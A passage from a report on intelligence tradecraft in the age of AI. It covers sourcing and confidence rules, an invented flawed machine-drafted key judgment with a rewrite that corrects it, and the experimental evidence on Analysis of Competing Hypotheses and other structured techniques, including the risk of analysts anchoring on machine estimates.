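A machine could supply some of what analytic confidence requires if it showed how its estimate depends on the evidence. To test this, the agency might remove each report in turn and run the system again. If the estimate drops from 70 to 45 percent without the recruited source's report and barely changes without the report of fuel trucks, the judgment depends heavily on a source who has been wrong before. The agency might also run the system several times on the full set of reports. Answers that range from 50 to 85 percent are a reason for low confidence, but ten identical answers do not justify high confidence, since all ten could rest on the same false report.

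Neither check would reveal a report that the system never received, so the analyst has to judge what is missing and then choose the confidence level. The National Intelligence University notes that American agencies define and use confidence levels differently, and that the same factors affect both likelihood and confidence. An instruction for a model to state "moderate confidence" would need to specify which agency's definition to apply.

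### Whether a model can be a source

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the American sourcing rules. It defines a source broadly enough to include a person, a database, a tweet or any other item of information that contributes to an analysis. A paragraph from a language model seems to fit that definition. But the directive also says that a citation should lead to the most original source that presents the information in usable form. If a model takes a claim about fuel trucks from an imagery report, the analyst should therefore cite the report rather than the model.

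The machine's output is sometimes the most original source. If a system counts the vehicles in 10,000 satellite images, the total did not exist until the system produced it, so the analyst should cite the system for the count and say which images it used.

ODNI added rules for open-source work in ICS 206-01, a standard signed on December 2, 2024. Federal News Network reported that it covers citing AI-powered services. *Pangea Research's Sourcing for OSINT*, a practitioner's guide, treats AI tools as sources that must be described in enough detail for a reader to judge their output. The guide compares a model with a human source: training data corresponds to access, accuracy rate to reliability, and known failures to limitations.

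The comparison works well for a facial recognition system tested on thousands of known faces. It works less well for a language model's judgment about Country X, because there may be no relevant accuracy rate to report. The standard also covers only public and commercial information and the intelligence derived from it, so analysts who use AI on intercepts and agents' reports must rely on the general rules. The Cipher Brief's "AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It" reports that, according to the CIA's deputy director, analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI tells them.

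Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* warns that language models may invent sources. An analyst can catch this error immediately by opening the link. A model may also cite a real report that does not support the sentence attached to it, which takes longer to catch because the analyst has to read the report. Analysts can use ICD 206 to test for this second error. A source's relevance should be clear to anyone who opens it, and if it is not, the text must explain the connection.

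A citation can also lead to another summary instead of the original source. Suppose one agency publishes the recruited source's claim about the president, a second agency repeats it, and a machine retrieves both documents. The machine's draft then cites two reports that the president wants a test, though only one person said so. If the analyst's own product enters the archive, the next search may find three reports. An analyst who checks only that the links work will miss this double counting. The main defense is to trace each citation back to the most original source.

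ICD 206 also requires agencies to keep, for at least one year, a record of any source that may disappear. ODNI's examples include the transcript of a chat session. The rule predates chatbots but suits them well. Air University points out that identical inputs can produce different outputs, so a saved prompt may not reproduce the answer the analyst saw. The record should therefore include the answer, the prompt, the model's version and the reports it retrieved.

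### Proposals for new rules

McMahon, a government intelligence analyst, proposed in 2024 to add a paragraph on generative AI to the objectivity standard of ICD 203. The paragraph would require analysts to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. ODNI has not added it, though the 2025 AI directive makes staff accountable in similar terms. McMahon also suggested a standing group to study AI's effect on analytic standards, and a pre-mortem in which one committee would imagine how agencies will use AI and another would imagine how that use could cause an intelligence failure.

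McMahon's paragraph comes closer than any existing rule to requiring independent judgment, but it would not make analysts form a judgment before they read the machine's. He observed that a tool's suggestions may become hard to separate from the analyst's own thinking.

Proposals from 2026 put more weight on disclosure. A May article in *The Cipher Brief* says the standards should cover the data that go into an AI system, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. It acknowledges that the AI directive was meant to narrow this gap but says more work is needed. Recommendations from June would require analysts to mark AI contributions and describe the prompts behind them. Under these recommendations, agencies would also use several models alongside human judgment, preserve formal dissent and devil's advocacy, train analysts in the limits of AI, and keep audit logs so that reviewers could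 trace mistakes to AI-derived judgments.

Recording prompts helps reviewers see whether an analyst's wording slanted a summary. An analyst who enters "Summarize the evidence that Country X is preparing a test" is asking for only one side of the case, unlike one who enters "How likely is a test, and what points against it?" A reviewer who saw only the resulting summaries might blame the model for a slant that the analyst had requested.

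Marking AI contributions is easy when an analyst pastes in a paragraph, but much harder when the analyst reads a draft, closes it and writes the same conclusion in their own words. The judgment may then have come from the machine even though none of the sentences did. If the analyst recorded an estimate before reading the draft, the final judgment could be compared with it. Using several models could help if they make different mistakes, though less so if they are all given the same reports.

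An Air Force intelligence office has asked how anyone can verify that a language model complies with ICD 203, in a question published by Air University, the US Air Force's education center. Most of these proposals depend on the answer. Software can check some of this by confirming that each cited document exists, that the likelihood terms come from the official table and that no sentence combines likelihood with confidence. Human graders must judge whether a source description is fair or an alternative plausible, but Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned whether the scale that ODNI uses to grade products is reliable and valid. If two graders score the same human-written product differently, they will not be able to settle whether a machine-written one complies.

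Researchers have made limited progress on verification. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, found that most papers stop at drafting a report and do not produce a verified one.

### A machine draft and a compliant rewrite

Suppose a machine reads the file on Country X and drafts this invented key judgment:

> We assess with high confidence that Country X is likely to test a ballistic missile within 30 days. It is fueling a missile and has closed part of the sea, and multiple sources confirm that the president wants a test before the summit. No other explanation for this activity is plausible.

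The draft is clear and puts its main message first, as ICD 203 requires. It also breaks most of the other rules.

| Part of the draft | What is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "high confidence" and "likely" in one sentence | Mixes the quality of the evidence with the probability of the event | Uncertainty |
| "fueling a missile" | The image shows only fuel trucks, which also appear for drills | Evidence and judgment |
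| "multiple sources confirm" | There is one source, who has been wrong before; the machine also counted another agency's summary of the same report | Source quality |
| "no other plausible explanation" | A routine drill or a bluff could explain much of the activity | Alternatives |
| No mention of the engineers' leave | Omits the main evidence against a test | Argument |
| No mention of last month's product | The agency then judged a test unlikely | Change |
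| No citations | Readers cannot check any of it | ICD 206 |

An analyst who has opened every report might rewrite it as follows:

> Country X will likely test a ballistic missile within 30 days. We have low confidence in this judgment because the evidence is thin and partly contradictory. A satellite image shows fuel trucks at the launch site, and a public notice warns ships away from a stretch of sea for five days. One recruited source, whose earlier reporting was sometimes wrong, says the president wants a test before the summit. However, an intercepted message grants the launch engineers two weeks' leave. We assume that the shipping notice reflects a real plan. If it is a bluff, a test is unlikely. A routine drill would explain the trucks but not the source's report. A test would become more likely if the engineers were recalled and less likely if the notice were withdrawn. Last month,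 before we had the notice and the source's report, we judged a test unlikely. An AI system wrote the first draft of this assessment. Analysts checked it against the original reports and are responsible for the judgment.

In the published version, endnotes would cite the image, the notice, the source's original report and the intercept. This text is longer than the draft and much easier to challenge. A reader who thinks the notice is a bluff can see how that would affect the assessment.

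The analyst's rewrite corrects the machine draft's treatment of every item of evidence but keeps its conclusion of "likely," although the analyst's first estimate was 40 percent. ICD 203 has no test that would show whether the analyst learned from the draft or anchored on it.

The rule that the main message comes first may make anchoring worse if agencies apply it to drafts for analysts. A minister with five minutes to read needs the conclusion at the top, but an analyst who is supposed to reach a conclusion independently might do better to see the evidence first. No standard requires the machine to use the same layout for both.

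Reviewers can judge compliance only from what the agency published and the records it kept. In February 2026, the CIA announced that it was retracting or substantively revising 19 products that it said had fallen short of tradecraft standards and political independence (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them in a review of past work. Reviewers can find a missing alternative or a slanted argument years later, but they cannot recover an estimate that nobody wrote down. If one analyst reached 70 percent from the reports alone and another moved from 40 to 70 percent after reading the machine's draft, both could sign the rewrite above and receive the same rating.

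## Experiments on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) leaves a written record of the analyst's ratings, which the American analytic standards do not require. A later reader can use it to see whether the analyst ever considered a bluff. Agencies teach ACH mainly as a remedy for confirmation bias. Artner and colleagues report that Heuer, who devised ACH, found as late as 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the charter or resources to test structured techniques systematically. Researchers have run few experiments, and most are small.

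### The procedure, and a matrix for Country X

The current version has eight steps, which Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, set out in full:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the significant evidence, including assumptions and things one would expect to see but does not.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Working along each row, mark the item consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable to each hypothesis. Double the letter if the item is especially compelling.
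4. Delete items that do not help to separate the hypotheses, and reconsider the list of hypotheses.
5. Count the inconsistencies in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

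The fifth step is unusual because the analyst ignores every C in the matrix. The table below applies this step to three hypotheses about Country X: a missile test within 30 days, a routine drill, and a bluff staged before the summit. The percentage beside each letter is invented and represents the chance of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true.

| Evidence | Test | Drill | Bluff |
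|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel trucks at the launch site | C (90%) | C (60%) | C (50%) |
| Five-day shipping notice | C (90%) | I (10%) | C (50%) |
| Source says the president wants a test | C (60%) | I (10%) | C (40%) |
| Launch engineers granted leave | I (20%) | C (50%) | C (50%) |
| **Inconsistencies** | **1** | **2** | **0** |
| **Probability by Bayes' rule** | **65%** | **2%** | **33%** |

ACH ranks the bluff first because it counts the leave order and omits the trucks, the notice and the source's report, which are "consistent" with both hypotheses. Bayes' rule, starting from equal odds and treating the four items as independent, makes a test about twice as likely as a bluff. The trucks, the notice and the report are 1.8, 1.8 and 1.5 times as probable if a test is coming as they are if Country X is bluffing, so together they multiply the odds in favor of a test by almost 5. The leave order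 multiplies those odds by 0.4, which leaves them at 1.9 to 1.

The fourth step can also lose information. The trucks get a C in every column, so an analyst would probably delete that row as unhelpful. Deleting it lowers the odds of a test against a bluff from 1.9:1 to about 1.1:1.

The matrix also has no place to record how common each kind of event is. If 3 in 10 such episodes had ended in tests, 6 in drills and 1 in a bluff, Bayes' rule would put the probability of a test at 81 percent and of a bluff at 14 percent, but the ACH count would stay the same.

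Small differences in how analysts rate the evidence can also change the ranking. If an analyst rates the leave order "II", it counts as two inconsistencies, and the test ties with the drill. Yet even if the chance of seeing that order before a test were only 5 percent, Bayes' rule would make a test eight times as likely as a drill. Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH does not define what makes an item consistent or inconsistent.

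Even without percentages, an analyst may know that the shipping notice fits a test better than it fits a bluff, and the count leaves that out. A defender of ACH could fairly object to the decimals, since real analysts do not have these percentages and using letters is more honest than inventing numbers. The matrix was also useful here because it gave the bluff its own column.

### First impressions and the order of evidence

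ACH is supposed to stop analysts from holding on to the first plausible explanation. The most detailed test of this comes from MITRE, a research corporation that works for the US government. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tried to reproduce an earlier result from Army tactical analysts. Those analysts had estimated where an enemy would attack, then received 45 more reports that equally supported the two leading answers. Their confidence in their first choice tended to rise anyway.

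The MITRE experiment used the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause nobody has conclusively established. Twenty-four employees of a research corporation, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, considered three explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, friction produced a spark, or a sailor planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15 and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. Half of the participants had completed an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The other half just read the evidence and rated it at the end.

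The researchers chose the evidence so that the first two rounds favored ramming and sabotage. Later rounds contained evidence against both, and by the end friction had the highest ratio of supporting to opposing evidence in the researchers' ratings. People who revised their judgments as the evidence changed should therefore have ranked friction first at the end.

| Average points, first round → last round | Ramming | Friction | Sabotage |
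|---|---|---|---|
| ACH group | 43 → 36 | 23 → 32 | 35 → 32 |
| Comparison group | 38 → 43 | 30 → 29 | 32 → 29 |

Ramming finished first in both groups. The ACH group moved toward friction and the comparison group did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 12 people in each group, only a large effect would have been significant. Cheikes and colleagues called their evidence on anchoring weak for two reasons. Participants disagreed with the researchers about how strong the evidence in the task was, so some may have been right to stay with ramming, given their own assessments. Individuals also varied widely, with one person's points for friction falling by 42 between the first and last rounds and another's rising by 40.

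Cheikes and colleagues interpreted the result as a primacy effect, in which early information outweighs later information that contradicts it. Many earlier studies had found the opposite, a recency effect, but they typically used only a handful of items, so Cheikes and colleagues suggested that the amount of evidence might matter. The experiment cannot settle this, because no group received the later rounds first. If they are right, a system that ranks 300 overnight reports influences the analyst's answer through the order of the reports, even if it never proposes an answer.

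The results on confirmation bias were clearer. The researchers correlated each person's confidence in an explanation with how strongly that person rated the next round of evidence in its favor. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, and the two did not differ significantly. People seldom misread contrary evidence as support. They gave it the right direction and too little weight. Splitting the sample by experience produced the finding that later writers cite most often:

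| Correlation between prior confidence and later ratings | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No analytic experience | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Analytic experience | 0.30 | 0.18 |

ACH appeared to reduce the bias sharply among novices but not at all among people who had worked as analysts. However, the 0.77 figure comes from only five people. The significance test also treated each person's nine ratings as independent observations, which makes the result seem more certain than it is.

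Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, appear to report the same experiment in a journal. The title and the four authors are the same, and Dhami and colleagues give the same sample of 24. The two publications should count as one piece of evidence.

In 2019, Martha Whitesmith used an intelligence scenario to test whether ACH reduced confirmation bias and serial-position effects (the influence of an item's place in a sequence). According to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), she found no reduction in either.

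Working in groups does not seem to prevent confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which nine three-person teams of students used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every kind of team and was stronger when members started with similar beliefs. Since every team used ACH, the experiment could not show whether they would have done worse without it.

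### Accuracy

An analyst can be free of confirmation bias and still be wrong, so the more important test is whether ACH leads to better answers. In the first experiment, published in 2000, Air Force master sergeant Robert Folker evaluated structured hypothesis testing with analysts at US military intelligence centers. Artner and colleagues report that the method markedly improved accuracy on one of two problems and had little effect on the other. Each problem had fewer than 20 items of evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Folker concluded that analysis would benefit from more structured methods. Improvement on one of two problems is weak support for that conclusion, though the result did come from working analysts.

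In the strongest test so far, 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization were randomly assigned to two groups. The organization's own trainers gave one group half a day of ACH training before the task and gave the other group the same training afterward. Both groups read about a captive from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They learned 12 facts about the captive and how common each trait was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, again treating the facts as independent, the captive had a 46 percent chance of being from the Conda, the second-largest tribe, and a 31 percent chance of being from the Dengo, the largest.

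Dhami and colleagues analyzed what the analysts wrote as they worked:

| What analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Used all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as tied | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
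| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Random guessing would have found the right tribe a quarter of the time, so neither group did well. ACH made analysts more thorough with the evidence but much less likely to use the base rates, and their final answers were no better.

The same 50 analysts then stated numerical probabilities in a questionnaire. Both sets of results come from one experiment, but researchers published the questionnaire answers separately in 2018, and people often cite the two sets as independent studies. Each analyst's four probabilities should have summed to 100 percent, but the sums averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the untrained group. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the difference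 in accuracy ran from 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse. That rules out a large benefit on this task but leaves open whether ACH did any harm.

One result in the questionnaire favored ACH. When analysts rated how useful each fact was, the ACH group's ratings tracked true usefulness far better than the untrained group's, with an average correlation of 0.68 against 0.17. But better ratings went with more accurate judgments only in the untrained group. Perhaps ACH teaches people to examine each row of the matrix carefully but gives them a poor rule for adding up the columns.

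Two later experiments found no benefit either. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that walked people through Bayes' theorem in parts. Neither method improved accuracy, and ACH made people's probabilities less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more often. So replacing ACH with a Bayesian worksheet would not obviously help. Participants also treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. When the researchers made the overlap more obvious, ACH users did this more.

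Karvetski and Mandel used more realistic evidence, which included words such as "likely" and the letter-and-number codes that agencies use to grade informants. They gave 227 Canadian university graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Since these cases had no correct answer, the researchers tested coherence, for example by checking whether a person gave matching answers to two cases with the same structure. The ACH group did no better than the group without a technique on any of several tests. ACH users also tended to rate evidence that favored neither hypothesis as if it favored one.

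### Adjusting and averaging estimates

The British analysts' estimates became more accurate after the researchers processed them with two statistical methods. The first, called coherentization, finds the closest set of numbers that obeys the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst assigns a probability of 60 percent to a missile test, 30 percent to a drill and 40 percent to a bluff. These sum to 130 percent instead of 100, so the method subtracts 10 points from each and returns 50, 20 and 30 percent. The second method averages the adjusted estimates of several analysts.

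| British analysts' estimates | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As stated | 23 |
| Adjusted to sum to 100 | 15 |
| Adjusted, then averaged over all 50 analysts | 9 |

Adjusting the estimates cut the error by 35 percent, and combining adjustment with averaging cut it by 61 percent. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts, so an agency would not need a large group. Adjustment also almost eliminated the difference between the ACH and untrained groups.

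These gains are less impressive when compared with uninformed guessing. Answering 25 percent for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, lower than that of the adjusted individual estimates. Much of the benefit of adjustment came from correcting numbers that were far too high. Averaging random numbers also reduced error about as much as averaging the analysts' estimates. But only averaging the estimates put the tribes in a more accurate order, so the group did hold some knowledge that its members' separate answers obscured.

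Other experiments had similar results. Karvetski and colleagues report large gains in accuracy from both methods. They also found that averaging the judgments people made before applying ACH was more accurate than averaging those made after it. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that adjustment improved accuracy in every comparison, both for forecasts and for events with known probabilities. The evidence from inside agencies is less certain. US intelligence has run a classified prediction market, which pools analysts' forecasts, and its evaluators reported that it beat conventional analysis. Mandel (2019) recommends such pooling but urged readers to be somewhat skeptical of that claim.

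Neither coherentization nor averaging protects against anchoring on a machine's estimates. If an analyst copies 70, 20 and 10 percent from a machine's draft, the numbers already sum to 100, so coherentization does not change them. Averaging cancels errors that differ between analysts, but it cannot remove a shift they all took from the same draft. To benefit from averaging, an agency has to collect its analysts' estimates before they see the machine's.

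### The case for ACH

Supporters of ACH have several replies to these results, and some of them have force.

Defenders of ACH can argue that the British experiment barely tested it. Half a day of training is short, and only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting inconsistencies alone, while 19 also counted supporting evidence. The comparison group also received some guidance, with instructions to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. This may have given them some of the benefit of ACH without the matrix.

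Following ACH more strictly would not have fixed its results on this task. If a fact about the captive counts as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of the tribe's members share it, the Conda, the most likely tribe, has five inconsistencies, as does each of the two least likely tribes. The Dengo, the second most likely, has seven. An analyst could put the Conda first by doubling the penalty for the rarest traits and dropping two facts that barely separate the tribes, but ACH leaves those choices to the analyst. Analysts might also avoid ACH even with more training. Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which Army intelligence officers did so despite training and repeated instructions to use it.

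Another reply is that tidy puzzles understate the value of a technique designed for messy problems. Dhami and colleagues answer that if ACH does not help when every fact is precise and reliable, it is unlikely to help when facts are vague or deceptive. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a matrix is partly an aid to memory and people need little help remembering 12 facts on one page. The Iowa experiment, with 60 items and conflicting expert testimony, was a better test of that benefit. Its results slightly favored ACH on anchoring but were too imprecise to be conclusive. The graffiti experiment added vague wording and doubtful informants and found no benefit, but its participants were members of the public who chose between only two hypotheses.

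The split in the Iowa results suggests that ACH may help beginners more. The results from the British analysts, who had worked in the job for an average of only 14 months, are a partial test of this, and ACH did not improve their accuracy. The findings are compatible because the Iowa one concerns biased weighting of evidence and the British one concerns correct answers. Together, they give an agency little reason to expect better judgments from new recruits who use ACH.

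The claim that ACH helps analysts think of more hypotheses has barely been tested. Participants were given all the hypotheses in the British task (four tribes), the Iowa task (three explanations) and the graffiti cases (two explanations). Dhami and colleagues describe experiments with 27 junior engineers in which ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than two other techniques. The sample was small, and the other techniques were not designed for testing hypotheses.

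Transparency is the best argument for ACH. Artner and colleagues note that structured techniques let readers see how analysts reached a conclusion and challenge it with different assumptions. In the British data, however, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a reader who took the matrix as the reasoning behind the answer would have been wrong in those cases. Still, a reviewer needs a matrix to spot such a mismatch, and 16 of the 25 untrained analysts drew one without being prompted. Analysts could therefore keep the matrix for the record and drop the counting rule.

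Modified versions already move in that direction. In a method from a UK Defence Intelligence handbook, analysts score from 0 to 4 how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. This counts supporting evidence, and on the Country X matrix it would rank the test first. But the method adds scores, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so several items that fit a hypothesis mildly well can make up for one that would be nearly impossible if it were true. Another version, Arg-ACH, prompts users to state their premises and answer critical questions about their arguments. In a study of 20 students, those who used it considered more and stated their assumptions more explicitly than those who used ordinary ACH. Dhami and colleagues found it unclear how such additions would reduce confirmation bias or improve accuracy.

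### What the experiments measured about anchoring

Of these experiments, only the one at MITRE set out to measure anchoring by name, and it used a narrower meaning than the one that matters for machine advice. Its participants formed a first impression from evidence, rather than being given an answer, and then changed it too little. Whitesmith's work on serial position is closely related, but it concerns the order of evidence. The other experiments measured confirmation bias, accuracy or coherence.

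None of these experiments included a machine's recommendation. The graffiti experiment used software to score each hypothesis, but the scores came only from the participant's own ratings. The experiments therefore did not test whether ACH would keep the missile analyst from anchoring on a machine's estimate of 70 percent.

The MITRE results give some reason for doubt, because people's existing beliefs influenced how heavily they weighted new evidence, and ACH did not reduce this among those with analytic experience. If an analyst reads "70 percent" before filling in the matrix, the same process could lead them to mark the leave order I instead of II. The finished matrix would then look like independent support for the machine's answer. There was also weak evidence that people settle on their view of an item when they first read it, whether they rate it then or later. This evidence is a finding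 of no difference among 12 people, but if it holds, an analyst whose reading of the reports was influenced by a machine's estimate cannot undo that influence by carefully completing a matrix afterward.

Analysts may also be tempted to enter the machine's estimate as evidence. Suppose the missile analyst adds a fifth row, "AI system estimates 70 percent chance of a test," and marks it consistent with a test and inconsistent with a drill and a bluff. The bluff now has one inconsistency, the same as the test, so it no longer leads. If the system based its estimate on the same four reports, the new row counts their evidence twice.

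## Evidence on other structured techniques and on training

Analysts have dozens of structured techniques besides ACH, and agencies also train people to recognize biases and correct for them. Studies of these methods measure three different outcomes, which are often confused:

- better-written reasoning, meaning a report with clear sources, assumptions, alternatives and arguments;
- less bias, meaning a judgment that depends less on things that should not affect it;
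- more accurate judgment, meaning an answer closer to the truth.

An analyst can work carefully, avoid anchoring, or reach an accurate judgment without doing the other two. An assessment can be careful and fully sourced even though its author anchored on a machine's estimate of 70 percent. A colleague who refuses to look at that estimate avoids anchoring on it, but may be less accurate as a result.

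### Better-written reasoning

Researchers have reported a large gain in the quality of analysts' written reasoning. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up a program called CREATE to help groups of analysts write better-reasoned reports. A University of Melbourne team built SWARM, an online platform for the program, where groups draft reports using a technique called Contending Analyses. According to the *SWARM Platform Team Analysis Guide*, members set alternative analyses against one another, then select the most promising. This is meant to avoid groupthink, in which members agree before independently considering different analyses.

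*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports the analysts wrote using their organizations' normal methods. The platform reports were better reasoned, scoring on average 1.37 standard deviations higher (a Cohen's d of 1.37). The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average platform report was better reasoned than about 91 percent of the others.

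That is a very large effect, and the participants were working analysts. But the platform combined a group, new software and a new technique, so the comparison cannot show how much Contending Analyses contributed. The platform also has a built-in framework for rating reports, which may have helped users learn what graders look for.

It is also unclear whether the gain would persist in an ordinary office. Wright (2020), in *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams*, tried the platform in a small pilot at an Australian government workplace and in a larger competition between teams from intelligence organizations and the public. He concluded that agencies could not adopt it for daily work without further research, because of technical and cultural problems, and that it was more immediately useful for training.

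IARPA also funded a more direct test of technique, by a team led from Syracuse University. The researchers compared unaided reasoning, a technique with a fixed order of steps, and a technique called TRACE, which supports reasoning without imposing a sequence. They had interviewed nine current and former analysts while designing TRACE, but the participants in the experiment were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants worked on invented intelligence problems, and the researchers scored their reasoning with a codebook. TRACE users scored higher than either other group.

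The finding suggests that a rigid sequence can hinder good reasoning. The experiment's one flaw was that a few participants were able to write comments in the source document, which altered one control condition in 40 cases. Because the participants were not analysts, it is also unclear whether experienced professionals would gain as much from the flexible version.

### Whether better reasoning means better answers

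Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that quality of analysis is a fairer test of a technique than accuracy, because circumstances change after an analyst writes and it is hard to say whether a probability was right. This is a good objection to grading a single forecast. It is a weaker objection to grading many forecasts, which shows how well calibrated the analyst is.

Quality of reasoning would still be a useful substitute for accuracy if the two were closely related. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 279 written arguments from teams that had worked on problems with known solutions, such as logic puzzles, probability questions and identifying where a photograph was taken. Raters saw two arguments about the same problem and chose the better justified one. When the teams' answers differed in accuracy,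 novice raters chose the more accurate team's argument 62 percent of the time and experts in judging reasoning chose it 74 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

So judged quality is related to accuracy, but even experts preferred the less accurate team's argument in about a quarter of these pairs. The link is probably weaker in intelligence work. Most of the problems included all the information needed to solve them, and raters who could solve a problem themselves may have favored the argument that reached their own answer. Nobody can solve the Country X question that way, and a well-argued assessment of it may rest on a planted report.

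Marcoci and colleagues also trained a statistical model to score arguments from automatically extracted linguistic features. Its scores correlated highly with the arguments' accuracy. But the arguments came from human teams, and a language model can produce text with the features of careful reasoning even when its answer is unsound. An agency that grades machine drafts by how well they read should separately check how often they are right.

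### RAND's review of published intelligence

Artner and colleagues studied analysts' published work rather than running a controlled experiment. They reviewed 63 classified products from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies.

| Sample | Products | Products that used a technique | Techniques |
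|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Alternative scenarios (3), assumptions check, indicators, Team A/Team B |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Alternative scenarios (2), "what if" exercise, indicators |
| DIA and CIA products on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Alternative scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups each develop a competing hypothesis. Indicators are observable signs, listed in advance, that analysts check regularly, such as the recall of the launch engineers to their site. ACH is not among the techniques in these 18 products, though analysts may have used it without mentioning it.

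The reviewers used the 2007 version of ICD 203 to assess products written with and without structured techniques. Products that used techniques had a clear advantage in considering alternatives and a smaller one in argument and in separating assumptions from judgments. Few products of either kind consistently described how reliable their sources were. Analysts who did not use techniques tended to assume that current trends would continue, although many of their products were incisive and some were outstanding.

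The main result is partly true by definition, because an analyst who builds three scenarios will discuss more outcomes than one who builds none. The analysts also chose when to use a technique, and all 18 products that used one dealt mainly with open questions about the future, which lend themselves to discussing alternatives. The reviewers could see which products used a technique when they judged the products.

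Artner and colleagues did not examine accuracy. To judge accuracy, reviewers would need expertise in each subject and knowledge of the right answer. A careless scoring system could also reward analysts for easy calls and penalize those who make judgments from limited or contradictory evidence. Artner and colleagues suggested choosing factual questions that reliable reporting later settled, such as the properties of a secret weapon that a foreign army later used in battle. Stephen Artner said in a 2022 interview that the intelligence community had not funded a continuation of the study.

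The missing test matters for alternative scenarios, the most common technique in the sample. The RAND report cites two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which building scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and his coauthor Randolph Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, rather than to predict one. That is a reasonable defense of scenarios as a planning aid, but it also means that an analyst choosing between a probability of 40 percent and one of 70 percent should not expect them to help.

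### Brainstorming and devil's advocacy

Two reviews of the wider research disagree about ACH. In his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart evaluated 12 core techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and ACH. A psychologist at a German federal university reviewed the same three in 2023 and found support for the first two but none for ACH.

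The later reviewer could draw on experiments from 2018 to 2020, in which ACH did not improve accuracy or coherence. Coulthart also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than seeking evidence against a hypothesis, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. Coulthart's favorable verdict may therefore apply to weighing evidence carefully in general, rather than to ACH's distinctive rule of counting only inconsistencies.

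Five people who work alone and then pool their lists produce more ideas, after duplicates are removed, than five people who brainstorm together. Coulthart likewise found that face-to-face collaboration reduced creativity, and his student experiment confirmed it. Analysts should therefore write down their hypotheses separately before they meet. The same reasoning suggests doing so before they read a machine's list, since analysts who begin with the machine's three explanations may add little of their own. But these studies counted ideas, and an analyst with a longer list of explanations for the fuel trucks still has to work out which one is true.

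In devil's advocacy, a person argues against the group's preferred view whether or not they believe the objection. For Country X, the advocate would argue that a government about to launch a missile has little reason to send its launch engineers on leave. Some experiments in the 2023 review measured predictions or group decisions, so they bear more directly on judgment than the brainstorming studies do. Coulthart also found that conflict tended to improve the quality of analysis.

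Artner and colleagues cite research in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people reexamine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their existing view. One explanation is that colleagues know the advocate is playing a part, so they can answer the objection without taking it seriously and then feel that their view has passed a test. The likely remedy is to find someone who actually disagrees. If one analyst recorded 30 percent before the group saw the machine's estimate of 70 percent, that analyst can defend their own judgment, and the manager does not have to assign a devil's advocate.

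### Insight as the goal

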